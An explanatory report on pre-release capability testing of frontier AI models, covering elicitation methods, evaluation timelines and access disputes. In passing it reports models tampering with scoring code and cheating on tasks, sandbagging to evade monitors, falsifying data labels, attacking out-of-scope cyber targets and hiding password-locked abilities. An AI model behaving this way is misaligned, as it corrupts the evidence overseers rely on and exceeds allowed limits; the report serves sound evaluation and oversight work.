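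US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes an early test by a mixed team, carried out in 2024 before Anthropic released the model. The team included engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both the US institute (the forerunner of CAISI) and its British counterpart. AI models graded most of the question-and-answer tests, and people who knew the correct answers checked the grades. Scientific experts watched the model at work to understand its limits, while machine-learning experts tested its safeguards.

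The biology results show what a mixed team can add. On multiple-choice research questions, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts. US AISI then gave it bioinformatics tools, which biologists use to analyse genetic data, and its performance rose, at times above the experts' level. A team that concluded from the first result that the model was incapable would have been wrong about some of the tasks. Avoiding that mistake required knowing which tools a biologist would use and how to connect them to the model.

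The two institutes used different cyber tasks and got slightly different results. Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of US AISI's 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. On UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges, Sonnet solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 29 per cent. These differences are small and may be within the margin of error, but a reader who had seen only one set of tasks could have been misled about which model was stronger.

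Outside teams that test models' biology capabilities now use both specialists and large automated test suites. For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics. People trained in bioinformatics are especially useful because they understand both the biology and the software. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio kept control of the methods.

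Uplift trials have grown even faster than expert panels. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic, where groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Amazon's trial, published a year later, had 527 participants. Its 46 technical and 32 operational grading roles were filled by 67 people, apparently because the radiological and nuclear panels overlapped.

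Trials on this scale take a lot of expert time. Amazon's participants wrote about 700 plans, and each needed at least four expert ratings, for a total of roughly 2,800. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of this grading among the main limits of their method. A small evaluator could not repeat this grading for every new model.

### AI agents as elicitation staff

AI agents have begun to take over some of the engineers' work. UK AISI, for example, used Codex to build its harness for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that probed the model's safeguards alongside internal and external testers. Researchers are also trying to automate the improvement of harnesses, as in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026).

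A coding assistant can easily produce an evaluation that runs but measures the wrong thing. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 ordinary AI agents, such as a hotel-search tool and a trip planner. With no special guidance, the assistants' code ran only 30 per cent of the time. The assistants also tended to plan sensible criteria and then write code that just counted keywords. Such code can be more dangerous than code that crashes, because it returns a score that can hide the mistake.

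When the researchers then gave an assistant written procedures, templates and up-to-date technical documentation, the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt rose from 17.5 to 65 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so unaided assistants probably do better now. But the improvement came from know-how that experienced evaluators had written down, and it is harder to write down how an attacker would use a model in a field where few people have worked. Researchers are only just starting to test directly how well agents build harnesses. *AgentSWE* (2026) sets coding agents 25 tasks in building, extending or improving other agents, because earlier benchmarks did not test whether an agent could deliver what a written requirement described.

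AI models can also read transcripts and grade answers, but their scores need correcting. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 100 items without seeing an AI judge's scores. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for one half of the items and 0.63 for the other, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher. The gap varied with how serious the content was, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it. Evaluators could use this judge to choose which transcripts to read first, but they could not rely on its raw scores to show that a model falls below the danger threshold t.

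Human reviewers still find evidence in transcripts that changes evaluation results. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and the estimate fell to about six hours. An AI reviewer might have caught the cheating too, but evaluators cannot yet depend on one to notice when a model fails on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed in evaluations without being detected.

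Evaluators have good reason to use agents despite these weaknesses. The users they are worried about can also ask an agent to build a harness, so a team that builds everything by hand may get less from the model than a determined user would. As engineering takes less work, the domain experts' time becomes the main constraint, because they still have to choose the threat, define a right answer and decide what a score means for risk. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could give the first scores and experts could check them. Experts would still have to grade some plans without AI help so that the team could measure the AI grader's bias.

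## How the time is used and how much is enough

A team with the right skills can often run its tests once within a few days. It takes longer to find out why the model failed a test, and whether it would have passed with a better harness or clearer instructions. A claim that the model can't do something depends on this slower work, and a short access period leaves little time for it.

### METR's procedure

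In its elicitation guidelines of March 2024, METR advised evaluators to fix or disregard failures that were easy to fix, and to count the rest against the model. It wanted the score to reflect what the model could do with moderate further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves.

Evaluators first fine-tune the model, at least lightly, so that it follows instructions and uses tools. They also need a harness that lets the model reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for it to process at once. If there are several versions of the model or harness, evaluators use the one that performs best, or test a selection and explain why they expect it to include the best one. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at following instructions needs more work before testing begins.

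Evaluators then practise on a development set, a group of tasks on which they can try as many changes as they like, and keep a separate test set for the final score. Without this separation, a team could adjust its harness to the quirks of particular tasks and report a score that the model would not reach on others. METR (2024) suggested using the public part of its own task suite as a starting point for the development set.

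After each round of practice, evaluators read the failed runs and sort the failures into three types. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause trouble on other tasks.

| Type of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
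| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Count it as a failure, unless treating it as spurious |

In borderline cases, METR also advises that a model's bad habit is probably a spurious failing if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, always underestimating how hard its tasks are is a spurious failing, but guessing sometimes too high and sometimes too low how many tokens an approach will use is a real one.

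The rounds continue until evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure on the development set. They must also have addressed all the major types of failure, or at least the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. They run the test set only after that, and real failures there still count even if someone then thinks of a remedy.

METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that counting failed runs as successes can overstate what a model can do. METR accepted that risk and also made it harder to discard a success. Evaluators may alter and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if the code has a clear bug or a new trial with people shows that the task is easier than they had thought. Without this rule, someone who wanted a low score could dismiss successes as flukes.

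Evaluators also look for signs that something has gone wrong. A model should usually succeed on the easiest tasks and rarely on the hardest, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, may mean the harness sometimes crashes or the instructions are ambiguous. A development score far above the test score suggests the team overfitted its harness to the practice tasks. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a model of known ability to see whether the result is plausible.

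A team with only a few days will still run the test set, because it needs a score to report. It will probably drop fine-tuning first, then the later rounds on the development set, and then much of the reading and checking. Testers need these steps to distinguish a limit of the model from a fault in the test. When METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent roughly one workday eliciting each, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that the models might do much better with another harness. Developers had already published those models, so staff time was presumably the constraint.

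### What has replaced the 2024 guidelines

When METR published its guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation under them or tested whether the three types of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". No experiment supported the limit of five causes, for instance.

Later guidance has made parts of the procedure more exact. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist that includes running a pilot study, setting a baseline and fixing egregious failures. Staff record both successful and failed techniques so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

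NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed advice on dividing up the tasks. NAAIMES is an international network of government AI institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as members. The paper recommends setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Teams often tune on the same tasks they later report results for, which NAAIMES counts among the most consequential mistakes in elicitation. The paper also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect.

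The percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small task suites. If a team keeps 25 of its 100 tasks for the final score, and the model's long-run success rate is 40 per cent, that score has a standard error of about ten percentage points. This makes it too imprecise to show whether the model is just below or above a danger threshold.

The NAAIMES document does not cover tests of AI agents, which now provide much of the evidence on cyber attack and autonomous work. It refers evaluators to other publications for these tests, including METR's 2024 example protocol. Evaluators of agents therefore still seem to lack a tested replacement for METR's three types of failure and its five-cause rule. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".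 UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) reported that AI progress had outpaced several practices used to manage risk. The institute hopes to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

### The o1-preview test of September 2024

METR's test of o1-preview is an early example of how much a few days of elicitation can change a result. The model was one of the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. METR had access for about six days, although some accounts say ten. In METR's first harness, o1-preview performed well below GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After METR spent four days working on the harness, o1-preview matched the best public model.

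Even then, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because a small amount of work had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The model's reasoning and planning also seemed strong to people who read its runs. If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported that OpenAI's new model was a weaker agent than the old one.

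Evaluators today are less likely to start with such a poor harness, because developers such as OpenAI now offer them one that works with the model. But a score that has just risen sharply is still weak evidence of the limit of a model's abilities, whichever harness the evaluators used.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model scores 20 per cent on a set of dangerous tasks, and experts have set the danger threshold at 50 per cent. Five fixable faults in the test each lower the model's score by 10 points. One engineer needs two working days to find and fix each fault, and the score does not rise until the fix is finished.

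| Working days spent on fixes | Faults fixed | Score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | Below the threshold |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | Below the threshold |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | Below the threshold |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | At the threshold |
| 10 | 5 | 70% | Above the threshold |

A team that reported after three or five days would support a false claim that the model lacks the capability. The model would be the same on day five as on day ten. In the notation of the first section, the team on day five has a score s of 40 against a threshold t of 50, and it does not know that the further gain g is 30.

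If the team also needs two days to connect the model and two to write its report, ten working days of access leave six for fixes, just enough to reach the threshold. With seven days of access, the team has only three for fixes and reports 30 per cent.

More staff could shorten the work. Two engineers working on separate faults would fix all five in six days, but only if the faults are known at the start, and often they aren't. If a bug stops every run after ten minutes, nobody will discover that the model loses track of its task after an hour, so the second engineer has to wait for the first to fix the bug.

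METR's rule on spurious failures offers a quicker way to avoid the false claim that a low score shows the model's limit. By day three, a team that had read its failed runs could report that the model scored 30 per cent and would have scored 70 per cent if every easily fixed failure counted as a success. The higher figure might be too high, because a repaired run could still fail later for a real reason. But with both figures, the developer could not reasonably treat 30 per cent as the model's limit, and would know how much higher the score might go with more testing time.

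### UK AISI's estimates

How long testing takes depends on how much the first results worry the evaluators. In its account of its first year, UK AISI estimated that it could run automated tests within a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Concerning or surprising results would lead to another one to two weeks of model-specific elicitation and some expert red-teaming. A large jump in capability, or more worrying findings, would call for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which could take several weeks.

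A model that triggered every stage in sequence could therefore need more than a month. UK AISI presented this plan as an ideal it was still working towards. It also had low confidence that the quick tests would show a model's strongest performance, and left open how often they would miss something the longer tests would find.

These estimates date from 2024, when evaluators gave models much shorter tasks. Computing costs can now limit a test as much as time does. Ten attempts at one of UK AISI's cyber ranges can use a billion tokens, at 100 million per attempt. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent's configuration. A team that wants to compare several harnesses may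 use up its budget before the testing period ends.

More testing time does not solve every problem. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed because METR counted cheating in two ways, and extra days alone might not have resolved the difference.

### Stopping at a plateau

The team in the worked example had good reason to continue on day five. Each of its two fixes had added 10 points, and the model was 10 points short of the threshold. Evaluators can turn this reasoning into a rule by testing until several serious attempts to raise the score have each made little difference.

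Such a plateau is a better reason to stop testing than a release date, which normally reflects the developer's plans and has little to do with how hard it is to elicit the model's capabilities. A plateau is evidence about g, because if the evaluators' last several ideas barely raised the score, a user's next idea is less likely to raise it much. Stopping at a plateau also lets the testing time vary with the model. A team might reach one in days with a minor update, but a new kind of model, as o1-preview was, might take weeks.

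METR's five-cause rule is less strict than this, since it allows evaluators to stop while new types of failure are still appearing. That is sensible when the score is far below the threshold, but when the score is close, one of those new failures might account for the whole gap.

Evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as little difference, because scores vary by chance. If a model with a long-run success rate of 40 per cent attempts 50 tasks once each, it will score between about 33 and 47 per cent roughly two times in three. A change that raises the long-run rate by five points could appear to add nothing, and a team could declare a plateau after a few unlucky runs. NAAIMES recommends running each task several times, within the limits of the budget, to reduce this uncertainty.

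Even a genuine plateau may reflect the limits of the evaluators' methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning revealed the ability in models trained with a new, more resistant method. A team that tried twenty prompts on one of those models would have seen a convincing plateau far below the model's real ability.

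The researchers built these models to resist elicitation, so ordinary models may be easier to test. But a model that underperformed on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI pushed it to, could produce the same flat scores. METR suggested checking for this problem by running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model. If the locked and unlocked versions get different scores, the evaluators know their procedure can miss a hidden ability.

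One fault can also hide the benefit of fixing another. Suppose two of the five faults in the worked example affect the same tasks, so the model succeeds only after the engineer has fixed both. The first fix adds nothing and the second adds 20 points, so a team that gave up after the first would miss the largest gain.

Evaluators can also go wrong by measuring a plateau along only one dimension. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models, it expected more tokens to help little, except with Qwen2.5-72B, which was hard to run at a higher budget because of an unreliable connection. METR still thought that a different harness might improve performance a great deal. Before declaring a plateau, evaluators should try better instructions, better tools and a larger computing budget, as well as fine-tuning if the threat model includes people who could do it. They should also combine these changes, since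 *The Elicitation Game* found signs that techniques work better together.

If access ends while the score is still rising, the evaluators should call the score a lower bound and report how much their last few changes raised it.

### Work before access begins

Evaluators can do much of their work before the developer hands over the model. UK AISI designs its evaluations in advance so that staff can run them as soon as they get access. It writes down the threat, tasks, baselines and scoring method, and drafts the report, including the form its main claims will take. Research directors and outside advisers can then comment without using up the access window. Staff can only work out the final prompts and tool settings once they have the model.

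A team can also test its harness on an older model. If the team in the worked example had found and fixed two of the five faults this way, it would have started at 40 per cent, reached the threshold on day two and finished all the fixes on day six. Once the new model arrives, NAAIMES advises starting with small runs to catch bugs before the larger ones. It also suggests comparing some early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean the evaluators are using a degraded version of the model.

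UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a proxy, a similar model that is available earlier. This could give evaluators weeks more for elicitation. But they do not yet know how to judge whether two models are similar enough, and late training could add the ability they are looking for. A proxy is useful for finding faults in the harness, but the final score should come from the model the developer intends to release.

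Preparation saves the least time when a model works differently from previous ones. For example, a harness that METR had developed on earlier models did not suit o1-preview. Developers can reduce this problem by discussing a new model's strengths and oddities with evaluators before access begins, as UK AISI asks them to.

### Priorities when time and staff are short

Many teams will not have enough time to reach a plateau, however well they prepare. INESIA, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, has published advice for them under the title *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises evaluators to start by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It then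 advises them to use light tests to find out whether deeper ones are worthwhile, and to report the limitations of their work.

For an inability claim, a score at or above the danger threshold would change the decision. A team with three days should therefore concentrate on the tasks that matter most to the threat and on failures that look fixable. This narrows coverage, so the report should name the areas the team did not test.

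INESIA's advice to start with light tests is sensible, but it carries the same risk as UK AISI's stages. In the worked example, the first score was 30 points below the threshold, which many people would consider a comfortable margin. A team that saw only this score might have decided that the model needed no further testing. Reading the failed runs would have shown them that easily fixed problems had together lowered the score by 50 points.

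Reading failed runs should therefore be one of the last things a hurried team gives up. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the NAAIMES network took a similar view in early 2026, agreeing that evaluators should check their results, for example by analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. They left open which elicitation measures should come first, and the network's July 2026 guidance still does not specify which steps a team with few resources should keep.

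## How long evaluators have been given before release

Where the figure has been published, outside evaluators since late 2024 have mostly had between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its release. Some have said this was too short to support a conclusion. Developers reply that tests now run faster and that evaluators can start on early checkpoints.

### The published figures

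miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Lists compiled this way can contain errors, but this one quotes a system card or evaluator's report for most of its entries. Its figure for o3 matches the system card that OpenAI published in April 2025. The September 2026 rows below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and, for the test that UK AISI did not get to run, press reports.

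| Model and release | Evaluator | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access through an API |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months | Access before release, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Access until testing ended |
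| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Work on earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluation work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Time to evaluate |
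| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluation work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Access, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint came 12 days before release |
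| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Access through an API |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | "Limited" | Testing |

The lengths are hard to compare because people count different things. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, while METR wrote of three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from a Thursday to the next Thursday and included six weekdays. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, so the 12 days before release included only eight weekdays. Apollo has indicated that it spent less time than that on testing.

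Access can also be less useful than its length suggests. Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days, but only two of those days included high-rate access to a checkpoint with a visible chain of thought. When UK AISI tested the same model, the API often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning. On long simulated cyber attacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

Evaluators had months with the models of 2023 and early 2024, but their work was less structured. OpenAI began recruiting experts to "qualitatively probe" GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, so that period includes time spent recruiting. Red teamers used various snapshots of GPT-4o over about ten weeks, but OpenAI did not state how long any individual red teamer had.

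Since then, METR's testing time has increased and UK AISI's has fallen. METR had about a week with o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, and two or three weeks on each of the four later occasions in the table. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and, less than three months later, three working days with Opus 4.6. In 2024, the institute estimated that three working days were enough only to run its automated tests, without quality checks or reporting.

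The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations, and METR's access to GPT-5 came closest to that. METR received its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release, but it shared preliminary results after 16, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the release.

These figures are probably unrepresentative, though it is hard to tell in which direction, because evaluators who felt rushed and developers who allowed plenty of time both have a reason to publish the number of days. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, which miclchen's list leaves out. In the o3 system card, OpenAI gave the length of METR's work but not that of Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, or the American and British institutes. In the Astra card, it gave the length of Apollo's work but not SecureBio's.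 Nearly all the rows concern OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table shows almost nothing about how long other companies allow.

### What evaluators and staff complained about

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, but testers had only days with o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the work said it was less thorough than before and short of resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

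METR had 15 days with o3, so the newspaper's description does not fit every tester. It may well fit others, for whom OpenAI published no figures. The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because it seems to set the six months spent on all GPT-4 testing against the "days" that individual testers had with o3. Still, 15 days is far less than six months, and o3 was a much stronger model than GPT-4.

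The report also included a complaint about fine-tuning, which bears more directly on claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, using custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included one result from a fine-tuned model, GPT-4o, on a biological task. Readers therefore could not tell what o1 or o3-mini would do after similar training, which anyone who stole the weights could have attempted.

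OpenAI replied that no standard required such fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. That reply addresses whether OpenAI broke any rules, but it does not include the missing results. Later that year, the company fine-tuned gpt-oss on harmful tasks before publishing the model's weights. The system card for Astra still lists fine-tuning among the methods that might reveal more capability than OpenAI's tests did, and describes the test results as a lower bound.

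METR complained briefly that it had tested o3 "over only three weeks". In that time it found that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, longer than METR had projected from earlier trends, and that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1 per cent of attempts. In one task, speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the functions that measured the time.

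More time would have solved only part of METR's problem. A model that games its score might also hide what it can do, and METR thought that detecting this reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. It saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but it might have missed it by looking only there. According to OpenAI's summary, METR also thought that outsiders who test a model only after training can give only limited assurances about its safety, and that stronger assurances might require testing during development.

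Apollo Research went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment. It had received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. By giving no verdict, it prevented anyone from citing a few days of preliminary testing as outside confirmation that the model was safe. But the public learned little from one of the few organisations that specialise in deception by AI models.

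Seven months later, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. This time it published results, but said they proved little. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions described the harm bad data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. By a common rule of thumb, zero cases in 20,000 runs means the true rate is below about 0.015 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

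That calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as it would outside one. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples included a statement that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness of testing and the short time it had, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. To learn more, Apollo would have needed different experiments, which take longer to design than the existing ones take to rerun.

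### The developers' replies, compared with the record

Responding to the Financial Times report, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. These do produce results quickly, and Apollo completed 30,000 runs in three days. But automation has done less to speed up the interpretation of scores.

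OpenAI's own tests of Astra illustrate the difficulty. In one automated biology test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI did not explain the zero. Its staff found from the test's transcripts that some interim checkpoints had inferred, from the name of a software setting, that only one protein was correct. OpenAI has since decided to retire the test. It also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after the release, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Neither problem seems to have changed the company's safety conclusions, but people had to sort out both.

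UK AISI studied whether people could detect misbehaviour by monitoring Astra. It completed four question-answering tests but not the tests in which the model acted as an agent, and it reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. This work is therefore also poor evidence that automation makes short access windows sufficient.

Developers can start outside testing sooner by handing over a checkpoint before they finish training. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. According to OpenAI's o3 system card, outside assessors received launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, but METR's published evaluation was of earlier checkpoints.

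Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing a series of GPT-5 checkpoints and involved more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is hardly an independent evaluator. To check whether a model had changed since the outside tests, a developer could, with little effort, run a sample of the evaluators' tasks on both the checkpoint and the released model and publish the two scores.

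Late changes to safeguards cause the same difficulty. After UK AISI broke through GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external red-teaming campaign had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly overstated, because other red teamers had tested the launch version, although they worked for OpenAI's campaign.

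Another argument for short windows is that a model only slightly stronger than its predecessor needs less testing. Anthropic reasoned this way when it skipped expert red-teaming of Claude Opus 5's biological capabilities. The argument is reasonable if the improvement really is small, but a general score can miss a large gain in one skill. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Mythos 5 159.46, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, an AI research contest. METR thought this was consistent with an above-trend increase in some AI research skills, though it also suspected that Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks.

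If a small advance in capability justifies a short testing window, a large advance should bring a longer one, but there is no sign that this has happened. Apollo had only three days with Astra, which OpenAI judged to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems of about 31 minutes' length without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, but even half that gain would be large.

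Testing can also continue after release. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o for about six weeks after its launch. UK AISI was still running experiments on Astra when OpenAI published the system card, because it had found that the model attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated cyber exercises. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not explicitly say whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. The institute did not yet know whether the model acted this way only when it recognised that the targets were fake.

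A developer that justifies a release by claiming that the model lacks a dangerous capability needs the test results before the release. If it cannot finish testing in time, it is better to assume that the model has the capability. OpenAI did this for Astra's ability to help novices create known biological threats. Astra scored above the warning level on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and further laboratory studies might have changed the conclusion. OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards anyway. Time mattered more for its claim that Astra fell short of the next level, at which a model could help an expert create a new threat. OpenAI based that claim on four tests, three of them new, and acknowledged that it was difficult to decide what score on the new tests should count as a warning.

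UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Anthropic described the arrangement for testing the model as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, the Financial Times reported. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access.

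The institute's absence mattered most for the evidence on cyber attack. In April, it had found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, but said it was getting closer to the higher tier. Anthropic supported this placement with its own suite of tests. METR had ten working days with the model, but it was studying the automation of AI research.

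UK AISI could have tested Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, after Anthropic released it publicly. But Fable 5.1's extra safeguards, which Anthropic acknowledges block some harmless cyber work, would probably have lowered the scores.

Anthropic gave the press no explanation. In its launch announcement, the company said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government and at the institute. Officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

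The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

People outside the government disagreed about what the decision meant. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The American lawyer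 Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

The Next Web suggested watching whether Anthropic's next leading model reached UK AISI before launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered the models launched that week, which were already available to the public when Politico reported it.

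The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

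If so, Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because the government wanted it to. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with that explanation, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed it. UK AISI tested Astra in the same period, but this does not rule out the explanation, because American officials may have tested Astra first.

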